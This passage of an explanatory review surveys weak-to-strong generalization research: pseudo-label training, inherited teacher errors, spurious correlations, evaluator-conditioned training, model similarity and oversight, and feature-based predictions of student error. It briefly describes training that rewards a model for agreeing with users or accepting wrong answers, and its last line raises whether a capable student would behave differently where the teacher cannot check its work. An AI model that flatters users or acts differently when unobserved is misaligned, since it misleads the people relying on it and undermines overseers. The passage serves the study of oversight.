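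A much simpler argument also predicts the decline. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a student with enough capacity and unlimited data should end up imitating its teacher. The distinctive part of Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory is its formula for where the useful range begins and ends, and the distillation results do not test that formula. For a student with more features than its teacher, their theory even allows extra pseudo-labels to help indefinitely in some cases. The experiments were published more than a year before the theorem, and their match with it is a resemblance noticed afterwards.

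These results are also a poor guide to how many labels a developer should collect for a particular task, because developers normally start with a pretrained student. Burns and colleagues' students were pretrained, and some got worse partway through training on human preferences, but those declines occurred within single training runs. To test the prediction about the amount of data, researchers could train separate students on increasing numbers of pseudo-labels, as Oh and colleagues did with handwritten digits, and check whether the gain peaks where a formula had predicted.

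### Mistakes that follow a rule

In the four-cluster calculations, the student corrected scattered mistakes but copied one that filled a whole cluster. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies a related problem involving *spurious correlations*, which are patterns that often accompany the right answer without being a reason for it. Photographs usually show cows on pasture and camels in desert, so a model may judge the animal by the background. Photographs with typical backgrounds form a majority group, and those with unusual backgrounds form a minority group.

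Their theory concerns regression on features fixed by pretraining. Both models can represent the true function, and the teacher makes mistakes only because its data are limited and noisy. A linear teacher on XOR, by contrast, could not represent the rule even with unlimited data.

The outcome depends on a, the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, and b, its share of the data on which the student trains. If a and b are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher given enough pseudo-labels. If they differ, it may never do so. The formulas are simplest when the two models represent backgrounds in completely unrelated ways. With unlimited pseudo-labels and a test set that is half minority, the errors are proportional to

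teacher: k + M(0.5 − a)²

student: 1 + M(b − a)²

Here k is at least 2 and is larger when the teacher represents backgrounds in a more complicated way, and M measures how far apart the two groups are. In Liu and colleagues' example, 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's data come from the minority group. The table gives the result for this example with k = 2 and M = 20, alongside results for two other values of b.

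| Minority share of the student's data (b) | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data used to fit it. The student in this example cannot reproduce the way the teacher's errors vary with the background, so it learns the average of those errors over its own data. If its data have a different mix of backgrounds from the teacher's training data, that average reflects the teacher's fit at a point where the fit is less reliable. More pseudo-labels help the student learn this error more precisely but do not correct it.

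The formulas assume that backgrounds vary by the same amount whatever the mix of groups. Combining two well-separated groups would normally increase the variation and reduce the penalty, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact numbers.

This theory's quantitative predictions agreed with simulations of the regression model. Liu and colleagues also report support from real classification tasks, but the benchmarks they name, including Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, are image datasets, so this evidence is more relevant to vision models than to language models.

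The proposed remedy is to train the student on the pseudo-labels as usual, then retrain it on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that gives less weight to labels it considers very unlikely. This does not require knowing which group each example belongs to. The method consistently improved results across ten teacher–student pairs, and it is meant for cases where the two shares differ widely.

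Retraining can remove an inherited mistake only if the student is less confident about that mistake than about its correct answers. In the four-cluster example, teacher C mislabels one cluster, but its labels agree perfectly within every cluster. A student of teacher C would therefore have no reason to be less confident about the mislabelled cluster, and retraining would preserve the mistake.

### Which feedback errors survive training

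*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. It suggests that a pretrained model may correct errors in its feedback when the intended behaviour is the simplest way to fit most of that feedback. If a simple but undesirable rule, such as agreeing with the user, also fits well, training is likely to reinforce it.

In the first of two small experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on political answers written from a progressive or conservative standpoint. In the second, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was rewarded for correctly judging whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, but it was also rewarded, to a varying degree, for accepting wrong answers.

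Their method adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, such as its political slant or how readily it rewards agreement. After training, the prompt describes an unbiased or strict evaluator instead. As a control, they trained other copies of the model with the descriptions shuffled.

| | Even-handed political answers | Wrong sums accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 47.4% |
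| Ordinary training | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% |

Ordinary training on slanted answers made the first model much less even-handed, as expected if models inherit systematic errors. Correct descriptions restored slightly less than half of the lost even-handedness. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

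The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. The extra reward for accepting a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and correctly rejecting it earned 1. If the values were spread evenly, both responses earned the same on average, so a model without the descriptions could learn little from the rewards about whether to accept wrong sums. With correct descriptions, six of the nine training runs succeeded.

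Neither experiment used a weaker model as the teacher or tested a formula from the toy models. The results do support the general idea that training can preserve errors that follow a simple rule. The method also requires a developer to know enough about the bias in the feedback to describe it.

### Teachers that make different mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tests with language models whether a student gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own.

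Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. The researchers therefore measure agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, on questions with more than two options, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

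The test covered 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 language tasks. Teachers had 1 to 3 billion weights and students 7 to 9 billion. The researchers measured similarity before the student trained on any pseudo-labels, so this was a real prediction of direction. They compared similarity with the student's improvement over its own earlier accuracy, not its gain over the teacher.

The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Accuracy explains much of this, because a teacher that is much more accurate than the untrained student tends both to differ from it and to have more to teach it. Controlling for the gap in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. The study is good evidence that differences between the models matter in addition to accuracy, but it does not show that they matter more.

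Averages over all the tasks and pairs put the improvement in context:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on pseudo-labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Right if either the teacher or the student trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

These averages correspond to a PGR of about 0.46. The last row shows that the usual ceiling is not an absolute limit. Students trained on pseudo-labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that teachers got right and students trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but some of it may be random variation between training runs, which they could estimate by training a second student on true labels.

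XOR clusters do not directly predict this result, because a student that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge to compare with the teacher's. Other simplified models come closer to predicting it. In Wu and Sahai's theorem, a student with the same features as its teacher cannot succeed where the teacher fails. Liu and colleagues' theory predicts larger gains when the two models represent backgrounds differently.

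Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If strong students come to share more of their teachers' mistakes, they may gain less from the teachers' labels. However, the researchers compared models of similar ability with one another, so the trend may not apply to a weak teacher and a strong student.

### Predicting a student from its features

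Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from a theorem and derived a measurement from it. In the theorem, teacher and student have fixed features and train only a linear output layer. The researchers separate each model's main features, which determine how it treats new examples, from minor ones that it can use to memorise its training labels. For n training examples with true values y, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model is approximately

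‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

P_w keeps the part of y that the teacher's main features can express, so (I − P_w)y is the part the teacher misses. P_s keeps whatever the student's main features can express of that missing part, and the student inherits only this part of the error.

In one of their examples, the teacher's main feature is a mixture of the true value and noise, while the student's is the true value. When 60% of the teacher's feature comes from the true value, the teacher's squared error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.40² = 0.16. The student does better than the teacher even though it fits the teacher's outputs on the training data almost perfectly. The student's remaining error comes from shrinkage, as in Medvedev and colleagues' model.

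A developer would not know y, so Xue and colleagues replace the formula with a bound that holds for any labels of a given overall size. They then checked in three settings whether teachers with a lower score produced better students:

- 150 small transformers supervised a chemistry model that predicted the properties of molecules.
- 22 embedding models supervised a stronger one on questions about ethics.
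- 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

The score correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. In the last setting, the researchers trained the whole student, which the theorem does not cover. Among the smaller teachers in that setting, the score also predicted the student's error much better than model size did.

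Of the studies on language models discussed here, this one links a formula to a test most closely, but the test checks only the order of the students, not the size of the error that the formula gives. To calculate the score, researchers must choose how many features count as main ones and how strongly training restrains the model. For Qwen-7B, they also had to use its activations before training as a stand-in for fixed features. Better teachers may have lower scores as well as more accurate labels, so a harder test would measure how much the score improves on predictions made from the teacher's accuracy alone.

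### When accuracy is a poor guide

*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a mathematical reason why measures that use no true labels cannot always work. In one of its examples, a teacher makes the same predictions in two possible worlds whose true labels differ. The student does worse than its teacher in the first world (a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better in the second (8.25 against 11.25). All the unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so a developer could not tell them apart without some true labels or further assumptions.

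The paper also tests how well a teacher's accuracy predicts its value to the student in a simulated collection of teachers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the teachers' errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. The researchers built this collection to illustrate that accuracy can be misleading, and they leave open whether this is common in practice.

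In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, however, the teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. That single measure was enough to predict the student's performance for a given student size and amount of data. The teachers shared a basic design and a source of text, so they may have made similar kinds of mistakes. Accuracy could be a good guide for choosing among such similar teachers but a poor one when a developer has to choose between a language model, a set of simple rules and a human expert.

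Busbridge and colleagues found that, even within a model family, making the teacher more accurate eventually made some students worse. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which makes a very good teacher too hard for the student to imitate.

### Where cluster tasks make no prediction

In an XOR cluster task, every answer is one of two labels, so there is only one way to be wrong. An essay or a long program can be right in some places and wrong in others, and two good answers may have little in common. Calculations of the majority label cannot predict whether a student would copy a teacher's reasoning, its style or its habit of leaving out difficult points.

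The experiments with language models do little to fill this gap. Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice questions because researchers still lack a precise way to evaluate free text. Busbridge and colleagues' student models learned to predict whole texts, but a model can achieve a low cross-entropy by predicting text well without giving correct or useful answers.

Researchers cannot calculate a PGR for tasks without a checkable answer. A hard scientific question may have an answer that researchers don't have, and the two-worlds example shows that unlabelled data may then not be enough to tell whether the student has improved. When people's values differ on a question, there may be no single right answer, and researchers would first have to decide what counts as an improvement.

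Cluster tasks also give no indication of whether a capable student would behave differently where its teacher cannot check its work.
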